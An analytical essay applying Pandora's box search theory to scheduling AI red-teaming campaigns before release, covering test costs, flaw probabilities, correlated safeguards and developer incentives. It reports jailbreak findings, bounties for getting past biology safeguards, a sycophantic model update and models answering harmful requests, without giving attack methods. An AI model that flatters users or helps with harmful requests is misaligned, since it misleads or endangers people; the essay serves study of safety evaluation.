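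Adding a test to the gate can lower the expected cost of a round. Suppose a sycophancy test costs 5 and has a 0.10 chance of producing a blocking finding. Its ratio is 50, so it belongs directly after prompt injection. The expected cost of a round then falls from 92 to about 86, because the new test sometimes ends the round before the developer has paid for the cyber, sabotage or biology tests. But the model is also more likely to fail, so if every failure means starting over, the expected total cost rises from 247 to about 257.

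### Tests with shared costs or a required order

The simple ratio applies when each campaign has its own separate cost, but campaigns may share the cost of preparing a test version of the model or hiring a group of experts. Suppose every round of work has a setup cost of 30, however many campaigns it includes. Running the four campaigns one by one then costs about 160 on average. Running prompt injection alone, then cyber alone, then sabotage and biology together lowers the expected cost to 151. Sabotage has only a 5% chance of making the biology campaign unnecessary, which is too low to justify a separate setup.

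Shared costs can make the ratio rule fail badly. Harris, Nagarajan and Tan (2026), in *Sequential Testing with Subadditive Costs*, give an example with 100 tests. Each test costs 1 alone, but any batch costs at most 10, and the chances of failure are 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. A tester who always picks the batch with the lowest cost per chance of failure runs the tests one at a time and incurs an average cost of at least 50, whereas running them all at once costs 10. The ratio doesn't account for the certainty that completing all remaining tests will settle the matter. Harris and colleagues repair the rule by considering, at every point in the list, whether to run all remaining tests as one final batch.

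They also prove that finding the exact optimum is NP-hard even when the only complication is a fixed setup cost per batch. The problem is similarly hard for a searcher who wants only the best prize. *Batched Pandora's Box* (2026) adds a setup cost to Weitzman's problem and proves that it is hard even when each box has only two possible values, as all four campaigns here do.

Some tests also have to wait for others. A team may want to know what a model can do before it pays experts to attack the safeguards around that ability. Ünlüyurt reports that the problem is NP-complete when such requirements can take any form, though an efficient method exists if each test waits for at most one other. The problem is also NP-complete when test results depend on each other, but one method never costs more than four times the optimum. If the tests themselves can be wrong, the tester also has to count the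 cost of a false verdict. Ünlüyurt also notes that applications with real data are quite rare, so the theory has been tried little in practice, even outside AI.

### Every flaw gets fixed

In most red-teaming, it is natural to assume that the developer fixes every serious flaw it finds and that each fix prevents a separate loss. Fixing a flaw in the biology safeguards, for example, does not reduce the damage from data theft through prompt injection. Under these assumptions, the total value of the findings is the sum of their individual values.

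With an unlimited budget, the developer should run every campaign whose expected benefit exceeds its cost. All four qualify, and together they are worth 160 + 300 + 90 + 140 = 690. Neither the order nor the results along the way make a difference, because finding a flaw in one category doesn't reduce the value of looking in another.

Pandora's stopping rule does harm here. A developer that follows it stops testing after the first serious finding and gets about 653 on average instead of 690. The loss is only 5%, but it falls entirely on models found to be flawed. For example, if the biology campaign finds a serious problem, the developer stops without testing cyber, sabotage or prompt injection.

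The cost of following the wrong rule can be much larger, as these figures show:

| Policy | Value if only the worst finding counts | Expected cost of a pass-or-fail verdict | Value if every finding counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology first, stop at the first finding | 653 | 203 | 653 |
| Prompt injection first, stop at the first finding | 340 | 92 | 340 |
| Run all four campaigns | 647 | 210 | 690 |

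The cheapest way to reach a release verdict does a poor job of making a model safer. Half the time, testing stops after finding a prompt-injection flaw worth 200, and the developer learns nothing about anything else. A developer that uses a release gate therefore has to resume testing after repairing the flaw.

Choosing campaigns on a fixed budget is a *knapsack problem*, which means finding the most valuable set of items whose total cost fits the budget. A common shortcut is to rank campaigns by benefit per unit of cost. Prompt injection ranks first at 10, followed by cyber at 5, biology at 4 and sabotage at 3.3. This order makes sense if the developer doesn't know when the money will run out, but it can miss the best set if the budget is known. With a budget of 140, a developer following the ranking buys prompt injection and cyber, then sabotage because biology no longer fits. Those three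 campaigns have an expected benefit of 500, while cyber and biology together cost exactly 140 and have an expected benefit of 600.

Uncertain durations are harder to plan for. In *Pandora's Knapsack via Simple Policies*, Barak, Berlin and colleagues (2025) study jobs that cost money to start, take an unknown amount of time, and yield a reward only if they finish before a deadline. If jobs were free to start, a fixed order could always achieve at least a constant fraction of what a fully flexible plan can. That guarantee disappears when starting a job costs money, even if the planner can stop early. The losses can be very large when a job's reward barely exceeds its cost, because paying for one that misses the deadline wipes out the gains from many successes.

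Barak and colleagues show that a little flexibility restores the guarantee. The planner fixes the order of jobs in advance but skips a job if less time remains than the minimum set for it. For example, a red team might skip an expert biology study if less than four weeks remain and run a short prompt-injection campaign instead. In the four-category example, even sabotage, the least profitable campaign, has an expected net benefit of more than twice its cost, so a simple plan should do reasonably well.

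### Payoffs that depend on more than the best prize

Many real cases lie between keeping one finding and counting them all. For example, engineers may have time to fix only two flaws before launch. Beyhaghi and Cai describe work by Singla that extends Pandora's method to searchers who can keep several prizes, subject to a limit. Here the developer would use the same indices and order but stop at the second finding. That plan is worth about 688, almost as much as the 690 with no limit on repairs, because two serious findings seldom turn up before the last campaign.

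Olszewski and Weber's *A More General Pandora Rule?* gives the main result for general payoffs. It allows the payoff to depend on all the prizes found, as when a student samples courses in search of a major and benefits from every one. The payoff must never fall when a prize grows, and a prize must never add more when the others are larger. The paper also generalises the index to the smallest extra prize that would make stopping as good as opening one more box and then stopping, given everything found so far.

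They prove that this generalised rule can be optimal for all costs and all prize distributions only if the payoff has the form

h(largest prize) + g(x₁) + g(x₂) + …

where x₁, x₂ and so on are the prizes found, and neither h nor g falls as a prize grows. In words, the searcher gets something for every prize and a bonus for the best one. The problem is then Weitzman's in disguise. The value g(X) arrives as soon as the box is open, so the searcher can subtract its average from the cost, and only the bonus h(X) remains as a prize to compete with the others. Setting g to zero gives Weitzman's original problem. Setting h to zero gives the case in which every flaw counts, and the rule reduces to opening every box that is worth its cost.

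Pandora's stopping rule quickly loses its relevance if findings keep some of their value when a worse one turns up. Suppose that a finding always keeps a share *s* of its value, and that the rest counts only for the worst finding. The adjusted cost of a campaign is then c − s × pR, where R is the loss averted. Once this is zero or less, the developer should run the campaign whatever else it has found. That happens when *s* reaches 10% for prompt injection, 20% for cyber, 25% for biology and 30% for sabotage. So the developer should run all four campaigns if findings keep at least 30% of their value after something worse is found, which is a low bar given how different the four dangers are.

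Some simple payoffs don't fit the formula. Suppose three boxes are certain to hold equal prizes, and the first prize found is worth 100 to the searcher, the second 50 and the third 20. Opening box A costs 10, box B costs 30 and box C is free. At the start, each box would be worth opening even with another prize already in hand, so the generalised rule ranks them equally and allows the searcher to begin with B. If she opens B and then C, A is still worth its cost of 10, and she ends with 170 − 40 = 130. If she opens A and C first, B is no longer worth its cost, and she stops with 150 − 10 = 140. The rule permits the worse plan because it doesn't account for the later drop in the value of another prize.

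A simple policy can be enough even when prizes have diminishing value. *A more general Pandora's rule?*, a longer version of the work by Olszewski and Weber (2015), considers boxes that each hold either the same prize or nothing, where each additional prize is worth less than the last. The searcher should open the boxes in increasing order of c/p and stop when the next ratio is at least as large as the value of one more prize.

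This could describe a developer that cares about how many serious flaws a model has, perhaps because several of them would mean redoing the safety training. Suppose the first flaw is worth 6,000, the second 1,500 and each further flaw 300. If the developer finds nothing, it tests prompt injection, cyber, sabotage and biology in that order. After one finding, it skips biology, whose ratio of 5,000 exceeds the 1,500 that a second flaw is worth. After findings in both prompt injection and cyber, it stops, because the ratio of 1,200 for sabotage exceeds the 300 that a third flaw is worth.

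### Choosing one configuration to ship

Weitzman's model fits best when the boxes are rival versions of a product and the developer intends to release only one. The versions may be different models, or the same model with different sets of safeguards. Opening a box means testing a whole version, and the prize is the value of releasing it, counting both its usefulness and its remaining risk. The fallback is to keep the current product on the market.

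Suppose a model with strict filters costs 20 to test, has a 0.9 chance of being fit for release, and is worth 100 if it passes. With light filters, it costs 30 to test, has a 0.3 chance of passing, and is worth 300 if it passes. A configuration that fails is worth nothing. The indices are about 78 for the strict version and 200 for the light one, so the developer should test the light version first and the strict one only if the light one fails. As with omega in Weitzman's example, the developer starts with the option less likely to succeed. This plan has an expected value of 109 after testing costs. Starting with the strict version yields 103, because the developer would test the light version even if the strict one passed.

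The developer must also be able to return to an earlier candidate. Qin and colleagues distinguish three cases: the searcher must accept a prize at once, can accept it until a deadline, or can accept it at any time before the search ends. Saved models fit the third case, which Weitzman also assumes. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update, it restored the previous version, which it had saved.

But companies don't always choose a single winner. OpenAI says it often tests many small changes separately and then combines them into one updated model. Several changes in the April 2025 update had looked beneficial individually, but the company's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic. Testing each change separately doesn't show the value of the combination, so the combination needs its own box. Anthropic departed from Weitzman's model in another way when it released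 Fable 5 in two versions, one for the public and one for trusted partners, because it collected two prizes, each with its own benefits and risks.

A developer might also release a configuration without testing it, for example because the change looks minor. *Pandora Box Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* (2022) proves that finding the best policy is NP-hard when the searcher may take a closed box in this way. What turns up in one box can then determine which of two others to open first. A searcher can still guarantee at least half of the best achievable value by choosing the better of two simple plans, which are to follow Weitzman's rule or to take the box with the highest average value unopened. Beyhaghi and Cai report a stronger guarantee of 80% for policies that fix in advance which boxes the searcher must open before taking them. A company rule that every configuration must be tested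 before release restores Weitzman's original problem, as long as the results for different configurations are independent.

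## Where would the costs, probabilities and losses come from?

The calculations so far have used invented inputs. To calculate an index for a real model, a developer needs a cost, a probability and a loss for each risk category before the first campaign starts, and the cost and loss must be in the same unit. Published records contain fairly good information on costs, much less on probabilities and almost none on losses.

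### Costs

Developers already record much of what their tests use. The figures below come from Anthropic's June 2026 announcement of Fable 5, its July system card for Opus 5, and its September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works on many different harmful requests.

| Test | Model | Recorded effort | Result |
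|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty on safeguards | Fable 5 | Over 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak |
| Trajectory Labs, cyber safeguards | Opus 5 | About 100 hours | One task completed |
| 10a Labs, cyber safeguards | Opus 5 | About 16 hours | No task completed |
| Trajectory Labs, cyber safeguards | Fable 5.1 | About 74 hours and 6,500 requests | No working attack from Fable 5.1 alone |
| UK AI Security Institute, simulated network attacks | Opus 5 | Up to 100 million tokens per attempt | One of three networks fully solved |
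| Predicting whether virus shells assemble | Opus 5 | Up to 2 million tokens and 24 hours per attempt, 40 attempts | Above Anthropic's benchmark |
| METR, ability to do AI research | Mythos 5.1 | 10 business days of access | Below expert level on research judgement |

A developer can convert most of this into money. At Fable 5's list price of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, ten attempts that each used 100 million tokens would cost between $10,000 and $50,000 in total. At an invented rate of $300 an hour, 100 hours of expert time would cost $30,000. The cost of delay is harder to estimate and may be larger than either. A developer that holds a release for ten business days to wait for an outside evaluator loses ten days of sales, unless other tests are running during that time anyway.

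Cheap and expensive tests of the same danger can give different results, so a category of danger doesn't have a single cost. Anthropic skipped expert red-teaming for Opus 5 and ran only automated biology tests, on which the model did about as well as Mythos 5. But in a small experiment where each model had to plan a protein-design campaign with 24 hours and $10,000, Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs, while an early version of Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs in one of its two runs and none in the other.

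Some tests cost money mainly when they succeed. Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026) describes OpenAI's $25,000 bounty for the first prompt to get GPT-5.5 past its biology safeguards on all five test questions. If the developer pays a bounty *b* only when someone finds a flaw, the expected cost is p × b, and the index becomes R − (p × b)/p = R − b, which doesn't depend on the probability. In practice, the developer also pays staff to vet applicants and check submissions whether or not anyone succeeds. If that costs *f*, the index is R − b − f/p, which is still less sensitive to the probability than the index of a campaign with a large fixed fee.

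Costs also change as models improve. Bova (2025), in *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, estimates from existing data that a test task costs twice as much to run if it would take a person twice as long. The length of task that AI systems can complete has been doubling about every seven months. Bova defines a full evaluation as running from tasks the model almost always completes (90% success) to tasks it almost always fails (10% success). On these assumptions, the cost of a full evaluation doubles at the same rate, more than tripling in a year. Falling prices offset some of this increase. Anthropic priced Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at less than half of what it charged for Mythos Preview, released two months earlier.

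Bova then simulates an evaluator who wants to detect when a model can do tasks that take a person about two weeks, but who can't afford the full evaluation and drops the hardest tasks first. An evaluator who adds up success rates, giving harder tasks more weight, detects this late or never, because a model can't earn points on tasks that were dropped. Fitting a curve of success against task length avoids the delay, even with a much smaller budget. The simulation assumes that the curve keeps the same steepness as models improve, but Bova found that it varied a good deal in the data. If the result holds up, a red team with little money should consider how it analyses its tests as well as how many it runs.

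### Probabilities

The chance of a serious flaw can be estimated from the record of earlier models, but the estimate depends heavily on what counts as serious. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that its testers have found vulnerabilities in every system they tested. If any vulnerability counts, the probability is therefore close to 1 and the index is roughly the loss minus the cost. The record is mixed if only a universal jailbreak counts. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the Institute's experts found one for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. Outside testers found none for Fable 5, although the Institute made progress towards one in a brief testing window.

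Rates from earlier models also go out of date quickly. For certain kinds of request, the Institute found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. The cyber jailbreaks in OpenAI's tests also succeeded far less often against Astra than against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports a smaller improvement in the model's own conduct. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as Sol. In each case, a developer that reused the old rate would have set the probability too high.

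The error can also go the other way, because a newer model can be worse than an older one. In Anthropic's tests without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product gives its model), Opus 5 gave a harmful answer to 3.7% of clearly harmful requests, and Fable 5.1, released later, did so for 5.3%. Anthropic grades these answers strictly, and the system prompt on its website removed most of the problem.

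Forecasts from capability trends can miss large differences in a specific dangerous ability. Anthropic combines dozens of benchmarks into one capability score, on which Opus 5 reached 162.1 and Mythos 5 reached 161.3, a difference well within the margin of error. But when the models had to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks, Mythos 5 succeeded in 88% of trials and Opus 5 in 52%. An estimate of cyber danger based on the general score would have been the same for both models. The trend has also failed at least once, when Mythos Preview scored above the line fitted to earlier models. Anthropic now thinks this was a one-time jump that shifted the whole line upwards. Even a perfect forecast of a model's abilities would not account for its safeguards.

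Expert judgement can take all of this into account, but experts disagree. Anthropic asked specialists to rate how much Mythos 5.1 would help someone develop a chemical or biological weapon, on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (the insight of a world-leading expert). Two chemistry experts rated it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. The median among biology experts was 2. These ratings measure usefulness, so someone would still have to judge how likely a serious flaw is at a given rating.

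Companies usually report their overall judgements in words. In June, Anthropic called its judgement on Mythos 5's biological capabilities "much less clear" than for earlier models. When it later raised its rating of alignment risk to "low", it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". This is a reasonable way to communicate doubt, but a planner can't put these words into the formula. Nobody can check afterwards whether "low" was right either, because the company hasn't stated how often the bad outcome should occur at that rating.

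Even events after release may not show whether an estimate was good. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak. To score its forecasts, a developer would have to define in advance what counts as a serious flaw and let someone else decide whether one had been found.

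### Losses

The loss in the formula is the harm a finding averts, which is usually less than the harm an attacker could do. For example, Trajectory Labs' testers ended up with a working attack in four sessions with Fable 5.1, but each time they needed a second, weaker model to supply the critical steps. Anthropic expects weaker models could do about as well unaided. If so, closing the gap in Fable 5.1 would avert very little harm, however much damage the attack might cause.

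For common harms, a developer can start from companies' records of what stolen data, fraud and broken systems have cost them. No such records exist for the catastrophes that the most expensive campaigns are about. Anthropic's threat model for misaligned AI concerns actions that "irreversibly and substantially raise the odds of a later global catastrophe". To estimate the loss from such an action, a developer would need to know how much it raises the odds and put a value on the catastrophe, including the deaths of people who never agreed to the risk.

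Severity scales can help to rank flaws, but they don't show how many expert hours it is worth spending to find one. Anthropic, for example, grades jailbreaks by how much they add to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks they work on, how easily someone could turn them into an attack, and how easy they are to discover. The index subtracts a cost from a loss, so it needs both in the same units.

The average loss is especially sensitive to rare extremes. In the four-category example, a biology finding averts a loss of 20,000. Suppose this is an average, and the flaw would have had a 99% chance of causing a loss of 2,000 and a 1% chance of causing a loss of 1.8 million. If the chance of the larger loss is 0.1% instead, the average falls to about 3,800 and biology's index drops from 15,000 to −1,200. A developer could not tell from any history of past releases which percentage is right.

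### How much an error matters

The probability can matter just as much. If the chance of a serious flaw is 0.02, biology's index is 15,000 and it comes first. If the chance is 0.004, the index is 20,000 − 100/0.004 = −5,000, and a developer following Pandora's rule never tests it. The break-even chance is the cost divided by the loss, 100/20,000 = 0.005. A developer would find it very hard to defend 0.02 against 0.004 with the evidence described above.

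| Category | Chance of a flaw used | Break-even chance | Error in one input that would rule out the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 0.20 | 0.04 | 5-fold |
| Biology | 0.02 | 0.005 | 4-fold |
| Prompt injection | 0.50 | 0.05 | 10-fold |
| Sabotage | 0.05 | 0.015 | 3.3-fold |

The last column is the ratio of expected benefit to cost, so it applies equally whether the probability or loss is lower than estimated or the cost is higher. A developer that has bought similar tests before is unlikely to be wrong about the cost by a factor of four, but it could easily be wrong by that much about the chance of a rare flaw, and by far more about the loss.

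The order is less sensitive to the probability than the jump from first place to exclusion suggests. Biology stays ahead of sabotage at any probability above about 0.0058, so its place is the same at 0.01 as at 0.10. It moves down the list only between 0.0058 and 0.005. A developer therefore mainly needs to know whether the probability is above or below that band.

Underestimating the chance also loses the developer much more than overestimating it. Suppose only the worst finding counts. If the true chance is 0.02 and the developer skips biology because it believes the chance is 0.004, the expected value of its search falls from 653 to 360, a loss of 293. If the true chance is 0.004 and the developer tests biology first because it believes the chance is 0.02, it loses only about 21.

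A developer that only wants a pass-or-fail verdict has an easier task because it doesn't need to estimate the loss from a catastrophe. Biology stays last in the cheapest testing order if its probability falls to 0.004.

### What repeated releases can teach

Companies that release many models might be able to learn the probabilities and losses as they go. *Improved Regret and Contextual Linear Extension for Pandora's Box and Prophet Inequality* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies a searcher who faces the same set of boxes over many rounds. She knows the costs but not the distributions of the prizes, and she sees only the prizes in boxes she opens. The paper measures her performance by *regret*, the total expected value she loses compared with a searcher who knew the distributions from the start and followed Pandora's rule.

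The method is deliberately optimistic. For each box, the searcher takes the prizes she has seen so far, shifts some probability towards larger prizes to allow for what she may have missed, and calculates an index from the result. She then follows Pandora's rule with these indices. The optimism makes her open boxes she knows little about. As she gathers observations, the shift shrinks and the indices approach their true values. Without the optimism, she could keep avoiding a box because of a wrong estimate. For example, a developer that wrongly puts the chance of a biology flaw at 0.004 never runs the test that might correct that figure.

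With n boxes and T rounds, the method's regret grows roughly in proportion to √(nT), so the average regret per round is around √(n/T), which shrinks towards zero as T grows. *Bandit Algorithms for Prophet Inequality and Pandora's Box* (2022) gives a lower limit of the same order, even for a searcher who sees every prize after each round, so no method can do much better.

These results measure prizes on a scale where the largest possible prize is 1. With four boxes and five rounds, √(4/5) is about 0.9, so the guarantee is very weak. The algorithm's allowance for missing evidence is also so large that it would need 28 observations of a box before they affected the index. Until then, it treats every box as certain to hold the largest prize and ranks the boxes by cost alone. The guarantee can remain weak over much longer periods. If a biology loss of 20,000 counts as 1, then after 10,000 releases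 the average loss per release could still be around 0.02 × 20,000 = 400, ignoring constants and logarithms, while the best plan in the example is worth only 653.

A stock of past observations would help, but none exists. Beyhaghi and Cai report that the number needed grows roughly with n/ε², where n is the number of boxes and ε is the acceptable error as a share of the largest prize. For four boxes and an error of a tenth, that is on the order of 400 observations. Anthropic's system cards for Fable 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 all came out within three months, but even at that pace, observations from releases would accumulate very slowly relative to the number needed.

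A simpler calculation leads to the same conclusion. Suppose a developer thinks the true chance of a biology flaw is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.004, and that its campaigns never miss one. The probability of ten releases without a flaw is 82% if the chance is 0.02 and 96% if it is 0.004. After seeing ten such releases, the developer should lower its probability for 0.02 only from 50% to 46%. Ten releases would be much more informative about prompt injection. If the true chance is 0.50, the estimate will usually fall between about 0.34 and 0.66. But the index for prompt injection only rises from 171 to 185 across that range, so the developer has little need for the estimate.

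All of this assumes that the distributions stay fixed, but each new model has new abilities and safeguards. If the prizes can change in any way from round to round, regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, no matter how much the searcher sees. Her average regret per round therefore does not shrink toward zero.

More limited kinds of change are manageable. *Contextual Pandora's Box* (Atsidakou, Caramanis and colleagues, 2022) allows the distributions to differ in every round, provided the searcher first sees information about each box that helps her estimate its index. Liu and colleagues get faster learning from stronger assumptions. They assume that each box's average prize is a weighted sum of known features, and that the weights and the pattern of random variation around the average never change. For a red team, the features might include a model's capability score and the amount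 of safety training it received. The weights would have to stay the same from one release to the next. OpenAI credits part of Astra's resistance to jailbreaks to new training techniques, and a change like that could make old weights misleading. With n boxes, d features and T rounds, the regret is around nd√T, so a team with four boxes and three features would need thousands of rounds before the guarantee became useful.

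### Who pays for the loss

Even a developer with perfect estimates might skip a worthwhile test, because most victims of a biological attack would be neither its customers nor its shareholders. Suppose the developer bears a tenth of the biology loss, through lawsuits, lost business and damage to its reputation. Its private loss is then 2,000, and the test's expected benefit to the developer is 0.02 × 2,000 = 40. The test costs 100, so a developer concerned only with its own losses would not run it, although the total expected benefit is 400. The private index is 2,000 − 5,000 = −3,000. The developer would have to bear at least a quarter of the loss for its expected benefit to cover the cost of the test.

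If the developer bore a tenth of every loss, cyber and sabotage would also have negative indices, and the index for prompt injection would be zero. The developer probably bears a larger share of the prompt-injection loss, because attackers often steal its own customers' data. At a share of one half, the private index for prompt injection is 100 − 20 = 80, the only positive one of the four, so a purely self-interested developer would test only for prompt injection, the mildest danger.

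Companies clearly do more than this. Anthropic pays for biology red-teaming and initially diverted most biology and chemistry requests from Fable 5 to a weaker model, which made the service worse for some legitimate users. OpenAI monitors Astra's use of tools for misaligned behaviour "with significant compute cost". Concern for the public and fear of regulation and scandal also influence companies. But developers still have an incentive to test less, and they choose the numbers. When the evidence allows anything from 0.004 to 0.02, a company that would rather not pay for a test can pick the lower figure without saying anything demonstrably false.

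One reply is to use ranges instead of single values, which works better for probabilities than for losses. If a developer is unsure whether a probability is 0.02 or 0.004, it should calculate the index from the average. With equal weights, the average is 0.012 and biology's index is about 11,700, which puts it clearly first. The average falls below the break-even figure of 0.005 only if the developer is more than 15/16 sure of the lower value, and few people could claim that much confidence on current evidence. Losses are more difficult because the range may cover several orders of magnitude, and the top of it then largely determines the average. The index will put catastrophic categories first almost regardless of their costs, a ranking that a planner could have reached without it. Ranges also don't remove the developer's incentive problem, since it still chooses the ends and the weights.

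An outsider, such as a regulator, could set the losses by publishing a figure for each category that includes harm to the public and requiring developers to plan their tests with it. That would replace the private loss of 2,000 with the social loss of 20,000. A developer could still report a probability of 0.004, so an outsider would need to review the probabilities too. Making developers legally liable for the harm is less intrusive, but a company can't pay out more than it has. If it could pay at most 3,000, its private index for biology would be −2,000 even under full liability.

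It is more robust to require a minimum amount of testing for the rare and catastrophic categories and let developers use an index for anything beyond it. In the example, requiring a biology test that turns out not to be worthwhile wastes about 20 per model, while leaving out a worthwhile one loses nearly 300. The requirement also produces evidence about categories that a developer might otherwise never examine.

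A minimum number of testing hours would be easy to meet and might achieve little. The bug bounty on Fable 5 ran for over 1,000 hours without producing a universal jailbreak, while the AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short time. Skill and access evidently matter more than time, so a useful requirement would specify who does the testing, which version of the model they get, and how hard the tasks must be. It would also need regular revision, because by Bova's figures, a budget that pays for a full evaluation today would cover less than a third of one in a year if prices stayed the same.

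## What if a result in one category says something about another?

All the campaigns before a release attack the same model, so a result in one category can change what the developer should expect in another. If cyber testers get past the model's refusals in an afternoon, biology testers will probably have an easier time than the developer had expected. Pandora's rule assumes that results in different categories are independent.

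A developer that wrongly assumes the categories are independent has outdated probabilities as soon as the first result comes in. It can correct this by recalculating the indices after every campaign. Even then, it may overlook tests that are worth running mainly for what they reveal about other categories, because an index doesn't include the value of that information.

### How closely results move together

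A single hidden quantity explains most of the differences between AI models on tests of ability. The evidence comes from factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few hidden quantities, called factors, behind the correlations among many test scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applies it to 156 language models on ten benchmarks and finds that one factor accounts for 75% of the variation. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks. Some abilities still have little to do with each other, since the second paper also reports a correlation of only 0.04 between HumanEval, a programming test, and MMLU-Pro, a hard test of general knowledge.

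Safety tests have less in common. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compared 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. One factor explains only 47% of the variation, and three explain 77%. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both test whether a model refuses harmful requests, correlate at 0.89, so a developer that has run one learns little from the other. Truthfulness is almost unrelated to how strictly a model refuses. Models that do well on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench tend to do badly on a set of harmless requests that look harmful, because they refuse those too.

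In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) ranked 13 open models by safety in each category of harm on different benchmarks. Within a single benchmark, a category's ranking had an average correlation of between 0.66 and 0.84 with the rankings for the other categories. Rankings for the same category on different benchmarks had a correlation of only 0.29 for privacy, 0.37 for political campaigning and 0.39 for hate, harassment and violence. For these categories, the choice of benchmark affected the ranking more than the choice of category did. Part of the apparent link between categories must therefore come from the shared prompts and graders. A red team that uses the same staff and grading software for cyber and biology could likewise get correlated results even if the underlying flaws were independent.

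Three of the 13 models had been modified to remove their tendency to refuse. Two of them ranked among the four least safe models under every combination of prompts and graders in the analysis. Including such models probably raises the correlations, but it also illustrates a common cause, since removing one mechanism made the model less safe in many categories at once. A universal jailbreak has a similar effect without modifying the model.

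The evidence is weaker for AI agents, which matter most for prompt injection and sabotage. Li (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, catalogued 40 agent-safety benchmarks and tested whether models rank alike across evaluation dimensions. Agreement was 0.10 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), which is no evidence of agreement. This doesn't prove that the dimensions are independent, but a developer should be slow to conclude that a model that refuses well in a chat will behave well as an agent.

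Companies already reason from one result to another, at least between models. Anthropic judged the alignment risk of Claude Opus 5 to be very low partly because the model was no more capable overall than Fable 5, which already had that rating, and showed no new worrying tendencies. In its June card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic similarly notes that the model does not advance the frontier set by its more capable models. These inferences save a lot of testing, but an error in one assessment can carry over to the next. When Anthropic raised its assessment of alignment risk in September, it removed part of the support for its judgment of Opus 5.

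A developer choosing the order of its campaigns has one new model and already knows roughly how capable it is. It needs to know whether the categories share the uncertainty that remains. None of the statistical studies measures quite that, because they describe differences between models of widely varying size. A strong general factor can still leave a good deal of category-specific uncertainty, as the gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 on browser attacks shows. Safeguards may be a more important common cause, because a developer often doesn't know how well new ones will hold up until someone attacks them.

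### Two campaigns with a common cause

Suppose two categories rely on the same safeguards, which are weak with probability 0.2 (all the numbers here are invented). A campaign in either category finds a serious flaw with probability 0.8 if the safeguards are weak and 0.05 if they are sound. The two results are independent given the state of the safeguards.

Before any testing, the chance of a flaw in each category is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.20. Finding a flaw in one category raises the probability that the safeguards are weak from 0.2 to 0.16 ÷ 0.20 = 0.8, and the chance of a flaw in the other category to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.65. A clean result lowers the probability of weak safeguards to 0.04 ÷ 0.80 = 0.05 and the chance of a flaw in the other category to 0.0875.

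Each campaign costs 40, a serious flaw is worth 400, and only the best find counts. Both campaigns start with an index of 400 − 40/0.20 = 200.

A developer that ignores the correlation runs one campaign and, if it is clean, runs the other. It calculates the plan's expected net value as 40 + 0.8 × 40 = 72. But after a clean result, the second campaign is worth only 0.0875 × 400 − 40 = −5, so the plan's actual expected net value is 40 − 0.8 × 5 = 36.

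If the developer recalculates the index after a clean result, it gets 400 − 40/0.0875 = −57 and stops. This plan earns 40, a small improvement.

Now suppose that the developer can also buy a quick probe of the safeguards for 5. The probe reveals whether they are weak but is not a finding in itself. If they are sound, neither campaign is worth its cost and the developer stops. If they are weak, the first campaign is worth 0.8 × 400 − 40 = 280. With probability 0.2 it finds nothing, and the other campaign is then worth 280 as well. The plan earns

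0.2 × (280 + 0.2 × 280) − 5 = 62.2

The probe has an index of −5, because on its own it costs 5 and yields nothing. A developer that follows the index therefore never runs it, with or without recalculation.

| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Ignore the correlation | 36 |
| Recalculate the index after each result | 40 |
| Run a campaign and buy the probe only if it is clean | 47.2 |
| Buy the probe first | 62.2 |

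The third plan shows that recalculation can also make the developer stop too early. After a clean campaign, there is still a 0.05 probability that the safeguards are weak, in which case the other campaign is worth 280. The probe is therefore worth 0.05 × 280 − 5 = 9, but the developer stops because every index is negative.

A real probe would make mistakes. If it gave the right answer 90% of the time, whether or not the safeguards were weak, running it first would still yield about 52. At 75% it would yield 39.6, slightly less than the 40 available without it. The probe's assumed cost seems realistic, at least for automated tests. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues could estimate a model's scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench from about ten well-chosen prompts, which cuts the cost by 97 to 99%. They warn that a short test reproduces only the result of the longer one and does not show that either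 predicts safety after release. Their result also leaves open whether ten prompts could predict how well safeguards would withstand a determined expert.

Treating the categories as independent can do no harm when the common cause has a weaker effect. In this example, the two campaign results have a correlation of 0.56. Suppose instead that the chance of a flaw is 0.5 with weak safeguards and 0.125 with sound ones. Each category still has a 0.20 chance of a flaw, but the correlation falls to 0.14. A clean result in one category then lowers the other's chance of a flaw only to 0.17, so the other campaign is still worth running. The plan that ignores correlation has a value of 63. Running the probe first has a value of 58, because the developer would run the same campaigns whatever the probe found.

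### When a failure is a reason to continue

In the example, finding a flaw in one category raises the probability of finding one in the other from 0.20 to 0.65. The developer never uses this update, because both flaws are worth 400 and it stops once it has found one. But if every flaw counts, the other campaign is then worth 0.65 × 400 − 40 = 220. Under Pandora's stopping rule, the developer would therefore stop when further testing is most valuable.

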